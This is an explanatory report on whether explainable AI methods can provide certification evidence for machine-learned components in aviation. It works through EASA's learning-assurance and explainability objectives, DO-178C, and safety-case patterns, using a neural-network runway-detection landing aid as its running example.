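# Can explainable AI methods meet the assurance requirements of aviation and other safety-critical industries?

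## What must a safety-critical system show before it is approved, and why is machine learning a problem?

Explainable artificial intelligence (AI) techniques give people information about how a machine-learned model produces its outputs. In aviation and other safety-critical industries, where a fault can kill, a product's maker must show that it is safe before it enters service. Machine learning makes that much harder to show, which is why these industries have taken an interest in explainable AI.

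An aviation authority decides whether to approve an aircraft. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Certification is the authority's formal finding that a product complies with the applicable rules. Assurance is the planned work and evidence the maker supplies to justify confidence that the system meets its safety requirements. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that the system meets those requirements.

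Much of this evidence rests on a usually unstated assumption that an engineer decided what the system should do and can trace each piece of that behaviour to a specific part of the design. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from data. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that this breaks the central premise on which aviation built its safety record.

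### A camera that finds the runway

The company Daedalean built a landing aid for light aircraft that uses a neural network and is meant for use by day in clear weather. EASA uses it as an example in its concept paper on machine learning, which is early guidance for makers and not yet a rule. A camera on the aircraft's nose photographs the runway ahead, and the network marks the runway's four corners in the image. Because the runway's true size and position are on record, software can calculate the camera's position from where the corners appear. A cockpit display then shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path, sideways and vertically. Conventional software prepares the image for the network and smooths the position estimates afterwards.

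The aircraft may be several kilometres from the runway, which can then be less than ten pixels wide in the image. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels at that distance can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

Their own network for this task shows where the behaviour sits. It cuts the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and turns each patch $p$ into a list of 384 numbers, $z_p$. For each corner $k$, a final layer multiplies that list by learned weights $w_k$ to give the patch a score. The estimated corner is an average of the patch centres $c_p$, in which high-scoring patches count for more:

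$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_p \alpha_{pk}\, c_p, \qquad \alpha_{pk} = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot z_p}}{\sum_q e^{w_k \cdot z_q}}$$

A programmer can write this in a few lines of code, none of which refers to a runway. Whatever the network has learned about painted thresholds, tarmac edges or haze is in its weights. An optimisation procedure adjusted those weights to bring the network's outputs close to the corner positions recorded for the training images. The same is true of Daedalean's network, although its internal layout is different.

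A comparison of cameras and radar in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) shows why engineers use machine learning instead of writing the rules by hand. A radar emits its own signal, and engineers can model every step of detection from physics. A camera image depends on light, weather and background in ways that nobody can practically model. This is why learned models often do far better on camera images than explicit algorithms, and also why they are difficult to certify.

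### How severity sets the target

A safety engineer asks what happens if the landing aid fails before asking how good it is. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large transport aeroplanes, ties each class of failure to a probability. Its figures appear below with the assurance level that normally goes with each class. The assurance level is how rigorously the authority requires a component to be developed.

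| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
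| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the Concorde programme of the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one per ten million hours for accidents caused by systems. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. The number is therefore a convention, though it has held up in service. The FAA also warns that meeting it is not enough, because no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

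In EASA's use case, the landing aid can contribute to failures classed as high as "hazardous", and worse failures must be considered if the maker connects it to an autopilot. On a large aeroplane, a hazardous classification would normally mean level B, though regulators ask less of small aeroplanes. EASA says it will not at first accept machine-learned components that include level A or B items, and it does not let designers lower an item's level with the arguments they can use elsewhere. EASA would therefore probably not accept an airliner version of the landing aid at first.

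Software levels are needed alongside probabilities because probabilities suit things that break, such as a pump, whose failure rate engineers can measure. A design error has no comparable rate, since the software gives the same wrong answer whenever the triggering input occurs. According to the FAA guidance, developers traditionally caught such errors by testing a system exhaustively, which still works for simple systems but is impossible or impractical for complex ones. Makers of complex systems therefore use development assurance, a disciplined process for preventing errors and finding those that get in. A software level indicates how hard people looked for mistakes and is not itself a failure rate.

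### What ordinary software has to show, and where a network cannot

The usual process for airborne software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. The series began in 1982, and the 1992 revision expanded the levels to the present A to E (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), DO-178C is an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. DO-178C sets out objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met. A maker who chooses it has to meet every objective for the level in question.

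The document does not explicitly argue that all this makes software safe. Holloway and Graydon, working at NASA, reconstructed such an argument. They found that it depends heavily on system requirements and a safety process outside the document, and that the reasoning from evidence to conclusion is often difficult to discern. This matters for machine learning because, if nobody has written down what each piece of evidence contributes, it is hard to say what a substitute would have to provide.

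The process starts with requirements. Suppose that the conventional part of the landing aid must switch off its guidance when the estimated uncertainty passes a limit. An engineer can refine that into smaller requirements until a programmer knows exactly what to write. A requirement to find the runway's four corners to within two pixels can't be refined in this way, because no text or model can describe every way a runway may look under every condition of light, weather and sensor. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*. Developers instead collect images, perhaps millions of them, and assume that the data will complete the specification. A wrongly marked corner in an image then has the same effect as an error in a written requirement.

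The system must also be traceable in both directions. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, to show that nothing is missing, and every line of code back to a requirement, to show that nothing is there without a reason. Gariel and colleagues point out that a neural network's weights matter at least as much as its code, and that there are millions to billions of them. An engineer can trace the code that multiplies the weights to the requirement "run the network", but no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 and not 0.21, or what would go wrong if it were 0.21. Vidot and colleagues conclude that traceability can no longer demonstrate that the implementation is complete.

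Reviews have the same problem. A second engineer can check ordinary source code against its requirements and object to a specific line, but cannot check a table of weights this way because no single weight means anything by itself.

Structural coverage measures which parts of the code are exercised by tests derived from the requirements. At level C, every statement must run. At level B, every decision must also go each way, and at level A, each condition within a decision must also be shown to change its outcome independently. Code that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. Coverage is much less informative for a neural network, which performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all of the code. The network's choices depend on that arithmetic rather than on visible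 branches in the code, so testers learn very little about them even from full coverage.

The remaining option is testing. Daedalean's network takes colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, and at eight bits per colour the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. Ordinary programs can also have an enormous number of possible inputs, but a tester can read the code to find ranges of inputs that it treats alike, then try one or two from each range. A tester has no basis for doing this with a network. Gariel and colleagues note that its output can change suddenly between nearly identical images.

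Testing alone can give only limited evidence of reliability. If a system runs for $n$ hours without a failure, and those hours are typical of service, its failure rate is below roughly $3/n$ per hour with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one failure in ten million hours this way takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Developers don't test conventional software on that scale either. They rely on requirements, traces, reviews and coverage for the confidence that tests cannot give. Without these, they would have to rely on tests for confidence that tests have never had to provide before.

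Valentin and colleagues stress that it is hard to tell from test results alone whether a network has learned something general or is exploiting a coincidence in the data. For example, a network might locate the runway threshold by an access road that happens to lie beside it at most of the airports in the collection. It would score well on test images from those airports but might fail at an airport without such a road. Traceability and coverage are meant to expose this kind of unintended behaviour.

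DO-178C can still cover the conventional software around the network, as well as timing, memory and execution errors in the program that runs the network. EASA's guidance covers only models whose weights are fixed before approval, so the network in the aircraft is the one the authority examined.

### Learning assurance

EASA addresses this gap with learning assurance, which shifts scrutiny from the code to the data and training. It consists of planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that people have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust.

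Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code down the left side and the verification steps back up the right. For machine learning, EASA adds a peak in the middle, making the V a W. On the first downstroke, the developer sets requirements for the component and its data, then collects, labels and checks the data and plans the training. At the middle peak, the model is trained and verified. On the second downstroke, the developer converts the model into the version that will run on aircraft hardware. This is a separate stage because converting or compressing a network can change its behaviour. The last upstroke includes verifying the converted version, independently rechecking the data and learning steps, and checking the result against the original requirements.

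All of this depends on knowing what conditions the data should cover. The operational design domain is the specified range of conditions in which the machine-learned component is meant to work. For the landing aid, it includes altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation, time of day, weather, and image properties such as brightness and contrast. EASA uses the term only for the learned component and uses "operational domain" for the system as a whole. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole system, which can confuse readers who move between the two industries.

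The operational design domain partly replaces the detailed requirements used before. The maker uses it to decide which images to collect, the authority checks the collection against it, and a runtime monitor (a component that flags results not to be trusted) uses it to recognise conditions for which the network was not prepared. But the people who define the domain may leave out a condition that matters. If the network makes errors on wet tarmac and surface water is not among the parameters, the data can cover the whole domain and still miss the problem. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on a dataset of runway images, reports that published work on landing systems rarely sets out its operational design domain in detail, so outsiders can seldom check that work for such gaps.

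Generalisation is a model's ability to perform on data it was not trained on as well as its tests suggest. EASA wants makers to put a number on it. Vidot and colleagues give the usual form of such a guarantee:

$$\Pr\big(|r - \hat{r}| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the error rate that the maker measured on a sample, $r$ is the true rate over all the data the model could encounter, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. The margin $\epsilon$ shrinks as the sample grows and, in most versions, widens as the model becomes more complex. Deep networks are so complex that their margins are often too wide to be useful. The guarantee also assumes that the sample and the conditions in service follow the same distribution, so it depends on the operational design domain. Daedalean's team took runways into account when splitting its images, so that the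 test set included some runways the network had not trained on. Separate groups prepared the training and test data.

EASA says it excludes levels A and B, the highest, because it does not yet have means of compliance for some of their hardest objectives. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. They expected the first industry standard for such a process, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, later that year.

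### What kinds of explanation there are

Learning assurance gives an authority considerable information about how a network was developed and how well it performed in tests, but much less about how it gets from an image to an answer. Explanation methods are meant to explain that step. EASA has objectives for explainability as well as for learning assurance. The methods differ in three ways that affect their value as evidence.

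Engineers compute a post-hoc explanation after training, for a model that was not designed to be understandable. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. For the landing aid, this gives a heat map over the photograph. Daedalean's system came with such an analysis, meant to reveal whether the network relied on unusual markings or objects beside the runway. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow directly. It needs no separate explanation, so there is no question of fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. But a short tree cannot find runway corners in raw pixels, and if someone could write a readable model that did, there would be much less reason to use the network.

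Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as where the network placed the left corner in a particular image, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole. Most heat maps explain only one image, but certification concerns every landing the system will assist.

The kind of explanation needed also depends on the audience. Development explainability (EASA's full term is "development and post-ops explainability") serves the engineers, certifiers and accident investigators who need detail on how a model works. Operational explainability serves the pilot or controller, who needs to know within seconds how the system reached a result. Daedalean's prototype display shows the pilot an enlarged view of the runway with the detected corners drawn on it. The pilot can quickly see whether the corners are in the right place, but the picture doesn't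 show how the network found them.

People who work on certification disagree about how much to expect from explainable AI. Vidot and colleagues, from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, suggest that it could restore some of the confidence lost with traceability. Gariel and colleagues, from the autonomous-flight company Xwing, argue that existing techniques do not make a network as interpretable as traditional software, and they base their framework on data management and testing instead.

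Both can be right, because several kinds of evidence are missing. To replace traceability, an explanation would have to cover the whole model with high fidelity, since a partly wrong trace is worse than an acknowledged gap. An explanation can meet a lower standard and still expose an unintended function. One heat map that shows the network following an access road may be reason enough to reject it, although a thousand heat maps without that fault would not prove that no such shortcut exists. Explanations also add no hours of testing. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA's software guidance, allows a maker to depart from the DO-178C route only if the alternative ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

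## What do aviation regulators want explanations for?

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, with nineteen numbered objectives on explainability. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Of these conditions, only "reliable" concerns whether the explanation is true. A heat map of a runway photograph might help an engineer at a desk, but it would fail the definition if shown to a pilot ten seconds before touchdown, however closely it matched the network's computation.

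EASA wrote separate objectives for development explainability and operational explainability because different groups need different things from an explanation. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need to establish causal relationships between inputs and outputs, find where the model stops working well, spot bias, and support certification and accident investigations. Pilots and air traffic controllers, who work with the system, need to anticipate what it will do and understand what it has just done.

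The second issue also separates development explainability from operational explainability. It places the first alongside learning assurance, with the evidence on how engineers built the model, and the second under human factors, with displays and alerts. Different specialists are therefore likely to judge them, and an explanation that satisfies an expert on cockpit displays may be of no use to someone checking the model.

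### Engineers, certifiers and investigators

Under the first objective, EXP-01, the maker lists everyone other than the end user who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life. Under EXP-02, it works out what each of them needs. EASA says these needs should at least cover strengthening the link between input and output, detecting bias that remains in the trained model, and showing that the system has no unintended behaviour.

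For the landing aid, strengthening the link between input and output could mean showing that the estimated corner moves because the painted threshold moves in the image, and not because of something beside it. This is the closest EASA comes to asking for explanations that provide the traceability a neural network lacks, but it doesn't say how strong the link has to be. Remaining bias might mean that the network consistently places corners too far left when a taxiway runs alongside. Engineers can find such an error in test results, so an explanation would help mainly by suggesting the cause. Showing the absence of unintended behaviour is much harder, because most explanations cover only one image.

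The maker then chooses and documents its explanation methods under EXP-03. These methods can explain the whole model or a single output, and EASA refers makers to *CoDANN II*, its joint report with Daedalean on neural networks in aviation, for examples. For a whole model, an engineer can draw the filters, which are the small patterns that an image network detects, or find or generate the images that most strongly activate a given part of the network. For a single output, an engineer can fit a simple model that imitates the network around one input, display the network's internal activity, or compute a saliency map, the type of heat map described earlier.

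EASA calls these methods illustrative, because they apply mainly to image processing with one type of network, and it expects research to produce better ones. A maker therefore can't use EASA's mention of saliency maps to argue that they are acceptable evidence. EASA also sets no minimum fidelity. The maker specifies the need, picks a method and argues that it meets the need. A certifier can reject a weak argument but can't cite a threshold in the concept paper, and another certifier might accept the same argument.

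Explanation also comes after learning assurance in EASA's scheme. EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in a model's performance and says that explainability is "impractical" without this confidence. The order makes sense. If the landing network misplaced the corners on one approach in fifty, a perfect explanation of every miss would help engineers repair it but would not make it fit to fly. The engineers would still have to collect better images, retrain the network and verify it again.

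EASA does expect explanation methods to support learning assurance in return. It acknowledges that its W-shaped process may not make complex models such as neural networks transparent enough. The two positions are compatible if engineers use explanations to find faults during development but base their confidence on the data and tests. Nothing in EASA's wording supports using explanations to make up for thin data or poor test results, which would put the two positions in conflict.

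EASA wants makers to open the "black box" only as far as practicable, so a full explanation is not an absolute condition of approval. A separate part of its framework, AI safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains when makers cannot open the box far enough.

### Monitors and recorders

Many of EASA's explainability objectives have little to do with explaining a model's reasoning. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate how much confidence its output deserves, based on measurements or an uncertainty estimate. EXP-05, EXP-06 and EXP-07 call for runtime monitoring of the inputs, outputs and confidence level, and EXP-08 requires the maker to record the monitoring results.

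In the landing aid, an input monitor could compare each photograph's brightness and contrast with the limits of the operational design domain. An output monitor could reject a set of corners that could not belong to a runway of the recorded size. A confidence monitor could flag a position estimate whose uncertainty exceeds the limit above which the system must switch off its guidance.

EASA wants the input monitor to check both the range of each parameter and its distribution. A monitor can check the range one photograph at a time, by testing whether its brightness is within the limits. To check the distribution, it has to compare many photographs with the training data. For example, a winter of photographs from a northern airport can all be within the brightness limits but cluster at the dim end, where the network may have had few training images.

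EXP-09 concerns the recording of operational data, and EASA attaches five means of compliance to it, more than to any other explainability objective. EASA intends the data to help airlines monitor whether their crews use the system safely, makers check whether the inputs in service are drifting from the conditions they assumed, and official investigators reconstruct accidents.

The recording has to show the airline and the maker the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, and the sequence of inputs and outputs around it. Investigators must also be able to tell when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. The maker also has to supply the tools that make the data readable.

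None of this records the network's internal state. After an accident, investigators would know which images the network received and which corners it output, but not how it got from one to the other. EASA's guidance covers only models with fixed weights, though, so investigators could run the same version of the network on the recorded images and apply whatever explanation methods existed by then. A good recording may therefore be more useful to them than an explanation computed in flight.

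The last two objectives connect the monitoring to the user. EXP-18 requires training to include procedures for handling what the monitors report. EXP-19 requires that users receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on it.

A maker could therefore meet eight of the nineteen objectives (EXP-04 to EXP-09, EXP-18 and EXP-19) without learning anything about how the network finds a runway. These eight are also among the easiest to check. A tester can feed dark images to an input monitor and count how many it flags, but EASA describes no comparable test for an explanation method. It therefore matters which of EASA's explainability objectives a supplier claims to have met.

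### Pilots and controllers

EASA says explainability has to become something people can measure or assess in practice. For end users, it proposes five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Under EXP-10, the maker first works out what explanation each output needs.

One of EASA's examples of a system that needs explanations is an assistant that proposes where to divert a flight. EXP-11 would require the assistant to present its reasons clearly and unambiguously. Under EXP-12, the reasons also have to be relevant, which means that the pilot can use them to judge whether the proposal is appropriate. EASA suggests several things an explanation might contain:

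- the goal behind the proposal
- the assumptions and context used in training
- the usual way of reasoning, including the weight given to each factor
- the circumstances that the system took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of the data

For instance, the assistant might show that it ranked a more distant airport first because the nearer one had a crosswind, and identify the weather report it used.

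Relevance in this sense is a demanding standard, because an explanation that makes good and bad proposals look equally sensible would fail it. A maker could test for this by showing pilots both sound and faulty proposals and measuring how well the explanations help them tell the two apart. EASA suggests what an explanation could contain but does not include such a test.

Under EXP-13, the level of abstraction is the amount of detail in an explanation. EASA expects novices to need more detail than experts, and everyone to need less in an emergency, when a long explanation takes attention the pilot cannot spare. EXP-14 lets users adjust the detail where the system allows it. EASA also suggests that users who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation, while those who do not may ask for more. Pilots who trust the system too much may therefore see the least of the information that could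 correct that trust.

EXP-15 and EXP-16 concern timing. EASA says that if a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, an explanation may not help until afterwards. The user should be able to ask for more explanation when needed. EASA also counts training as a form of explanation, calling this latent explainability. A pilot who has learned how a system generally works can interpret its behaviour in flight without a message on a display.

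Under EXP-17, which is a single sentence, the maker should ensure the validity of the explanation for each output relevant to the user's tasks. EASA does not define validity here, and validity is the only one of the five attributes with no anticipated means of compliance. Other explainability objectives also lack one, but several of those describe familiar engineering, such as checking that an input is within limits, while nobody has a comparably settled way to check that an explanation is valid.

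An explanation could be "valid" in at least two senses. If the diversion assistant cites a crosswind at the nearer airport, the explanation might be valid because the crosswind is strong, or because the crosswind determined the ranking. A maker can check the wind against a weather report, but to check what determined the ranking, it has to know what the model computed. Suppose the crosswind was strong, but the model ranked the distant airport higher because of its longer runway. The pilot would see a true statement about the wind and a sensible proposal, and would learn the wrong lesson about when to rely on the assistant.

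Trust complicates the purpose of all these objectives. EASA's Francois Triboulet told Aviation Week, in *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, that the explainability work was meant to maintain the trust of everyone involved over a system's life. The concept paper more carefully treats explanation as one of many contributors to trust, and notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise a user's trust in the system. Such a warning may be the most useful explanation a pilot ever receives, but a manufacturer that judged explanations by how much users trusted the system would undervalue it.

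### How the demand varies with the AI level

EASA bases the amount of explanation it expects for end users on how work is divided between the person and the machine. It classifies applications by AI level, which is separate from the assurance level. At Level 1, the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions while the person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with remote human monitoring or none.

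| AI level | EASA's example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Better display of nearby aircraft | None beyond existing rules on cockpit and interface design |
| 1B: help with decisions | Assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A: cooperation, with tasks divided in advance | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | Enough to work with the system, including feedback on what it does |
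| 2B: collaboration, with tasks reassigned during the flight | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a shared goal |
| 3A: the system acts and a person can step in | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B: no human involvement | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

The table's explanation requirements depend on the person's role, not on how severe a failure would be. A Level 1A display could contribute to a serious accident, yet its maker would not have to give the pilot any explanation beyond what existing design rules require. At Level 3B, the table no longer requires an explanation for the end user, even though nobody is left to catch the system's errors.

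EASA expects development explainability to be necessary at every level and to vary mainly with how critical the system is. The engineers of a fully autonomous aircraft would therefore still have to explain its models to certifiers and investigators, and a larger share of the safety argument would depend on those explanations.

A landing aid that only displays the aircraft's deviation from the descent path belongs to Level 1. If it could also steer the aircraft through an autopilot, it would move to Level 2, and the pilot would need some explanation of what it was doing. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. If that is right, most of the explanations pilots see in the next few years will come from Level 1B assistants.

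EASA's initial limit on assurance levels applies at every AI level. It excludes airborne items at levels A and B, and air traffic systems at the highest levels. EASA is stricter with unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data that isn't labelled with correct answers, and will at first accept it only at level D or the equivalent for ground systems.

EASA attributes the limit to the missing means of compliance and limited experience in service, not to poor explanations. Its example of a hard objective is the bound on generalisation for unsupervised learning. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, similarly emphasises generalisation bounds in its summary of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, along with verification against a formal specification and stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain. A much better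 explanation method would thus not be enough to lift the limit.

### From concept paper to rule

The concept paper is not binding, and EASA says that following it does not guarantee approval. But manufacturers already encounter its contents through special conditions, which an authority can write to add requirements for a product's novel feature when the existing rules don't cover it. EASA finalised one, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, in April 2022. A year later, it reported in its AI roadmap that it was already using special conditions to apply the concept papers to certification projects.

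EASA set up rulemaking task RMT.0742 to turn the guidance into general rules and to respond to the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work starts from Issue 2 of the concept paper. EASA first drafts a general framework with its means of compliance, then adapts the rules for each area of aviation. The list of regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend has seventeen entries, from aircraft design and pilot licensing to ground handling.

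The first product was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reported in *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* that the consultation would last three months and that a second notice, planned for 2026, would incorporate the general framework into the rules for each domain.

The proposal still includes explainability, but for a somewhat different purpose. EASA told Halldale that operational explainability and human-centred design are meant to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. A pilot can know that a landing aid is unreliable in low sun without knowing how it locates a runway. Information about limitations is easier to provide, and probably more useful for many users, than information on how the system reached a particular result.

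EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. The limit on criticality seems to be looser than the one in Issue 2. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, describes an exclusion for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, while Issue 2 also excluded level B items, which normally correspond to hazardous failures. If the article is accurate, some systems that EASA would have excluded in 2024 could now be eligible. Because the article is not an official account, a maker planning a level B system would need to check the notice itself.

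EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 applications and more techniques. These include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent blog post on the opening chapters, reports that EASA has kept the division between development and operational explainability but proposes to relax its rules on assurance levels. Issue 2 allowed no reduction in level for items inside a machine-learned component. The new proposal would allow a reduction of one level if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set floor. Since the depth of development explainability depends mainly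 on criticality, such a system might also need less of it.

According to the same post, EASA now calls the operational domain and the operational design domain a "proxy" for traceability. Instead of tracing an output to a requirement, the maker would show that the model produced the output under conditions it had been prepared and tested for. This replaces traceability with a description of operating conditions rather than an explanation of the model. The substitute is weaker in one respect, because it can show that the landing aid was working within its limits when it misplaced a corner, but not why it made the error.

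A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 supports the same conclusion. It describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". This wording omits how the model produces its results, which is the core of the 2024 definition. The paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. The questions on AI assurance cover data, verification, generalisation and robustness. Explanations come up only in the questions on the human role, alongside alerts, overrides and training. The paper is a short introduction for other regulators and does not replace the concept paper's definition, but it suggests what EASA's staff think an authority should ask about first.

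Rulemaking was still unfinished in September 2026, when EASA presented both the notice and Issue 03 as proposals. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, showed the phase that includes RMT.0742 running until 2027.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants considerably more than EASA proposes. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants AI components to meet the same standards as any other component. Taken literally, its position would exclude most neural networks at any assurance level, including the one in the landing aid. EASA instead accepts some opacity in less critical systems and adds limits, monitors and tests.

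### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The FAA is less prescriptive than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and a programme of work, but no list of explainability objectives like EASA's. The FAA distinguishes AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn. It wants to start with lower-risk uses, build on experience, and rely on standards written by industry where it can. It also warns against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use the system. A maker seeking US approval would therefore probably have to agree with the FAA, project by project, on what any explanation needs to show.

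This makes the joint industry standard important in both the United States and Europe. The American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. It is a process standard, meant to set out how to develop an aviation product that contains machine learning and what evidence to produce, much as DO-178C does for conventional software. In June 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a paper comparing aviation certification with AI governance, listed ED-324 as still in development, with publication planned for December.

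EASA has said it will use this standard to help complete its anticipated means of compliance. The standard could therefore fill some of the gaps in the concept paper, including how to show that an explanation is valid under EXP-17. It is more likely to help first with data, training and verification, where makers already have measurements to report. Until EASA or the standards bodies define validity, each maker will have to propose its own definition and persuade the authority to accept it.

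## What would make an explanation count as safety evidence?

A maker that has to propose its own definition of a valid explanation also has to argue that its explanations meet that definition. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power make such arguments in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, analysis or other record that establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

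Engineers usually start with a broad claim about the whole system and divide it until each part is narrow enough for evidence to settle. Part of a safety case for the landing aid might look like this:

- Claim: the landing aid is safe enough for daytime approaches in clear weather.
  - Claim: the network places each corner within two pixels throughout its operational design domain.
    - Evidence: test results, including results on runways absent from the training data.
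  - Claim: the network locates the corners from the runway and not from objects beside it.
    - Evidence: heat maps of test images, reviewed by engineers.
  - Claim: the system switches off its guidance when the position estimate is too uncertain.
    - Evidence: requirements, code reviews and tests under DO-178C.

The list leaves out the argument that connects the heat maps to their claim. That argument would be roughly that if the network relied on objects beside the runway, the heat maps would show it and the reviewers would have noticed. The argument fails if the heat maps do not match what the network computes, if the reviewers saw only a few favourable cases, if a second run would have produced different maps, or if the software that drew them has a bug. Without the argument, a certifier cannot tell which of these possibilities the maker has ruled out.

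Lee and colleagues, who write mainly about generative AI, observe that classical safety cases are based on a well-understood design, while those for AI rely more on statistics. The heat-map argument is also statistical, so it needs numbers to support it.

### A pattern for the argument

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable outline for this part of a safety case. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The maker fills in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context, then has to support three further claims, that the method, the context and the format are the right ones.

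The claim about method is that the method supplies the type of information the top claim calls for and is faithful enough to the model. The right context means that explanations reach the right people, at the right time, where they work. The right format is one those people can understand. Ward and Habli expect the argument to develop with the model, from finding gaps in the data to explaining individual decisions in service.

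Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease with two neural networks. One turns an eye scan into a map of tissue types, and the other turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians also identify the tissues before making a diagnosis, so they can follow these two steps and check the map, although neither network is itself interpreted. Ward and Habli consider the map a faithful explanation by definition, because it is a step in the computation and not a later reconstruction.

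The landing aid has a similar layout, with a network followed by conventional geometry. An engineer can compare the corners with the photograph and review the geometry line by line, so the maker could claim that the system's main steps are transparent. But an explanation that supports one claim may not support another, and the corners cannot show that the network ignores objects beside the runway.

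An explanation's purpose also matters. Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements* that one project may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another may need to predict the model's behaviour because any accident would be unacceptable. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) likewise match explanation methods to people's reasons for wanting an explanation.

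The maker must still make the hardest decision in using the pattern, which is how much fidelity is enough. Ward and Habli warn that even high-fidelity post-hoc explanations can mislead. They may not capture causes, several quite different explanations may match the model equally well, and a small change to the input may change the explanation a lot. The pattern's top claim is about interpretability, not safety. Ward and Habli intend the pattern to be part of a wider assurance case, and a certifier would need to see how it supports the rest of that case. They had not yet tried it with practitioners.

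### An example from intensive care

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) includes explanations in a safety argument for a model that predicts whether a patient on a ventilator will be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to reinsert it urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient stays at risk of complications such as pneumonia.

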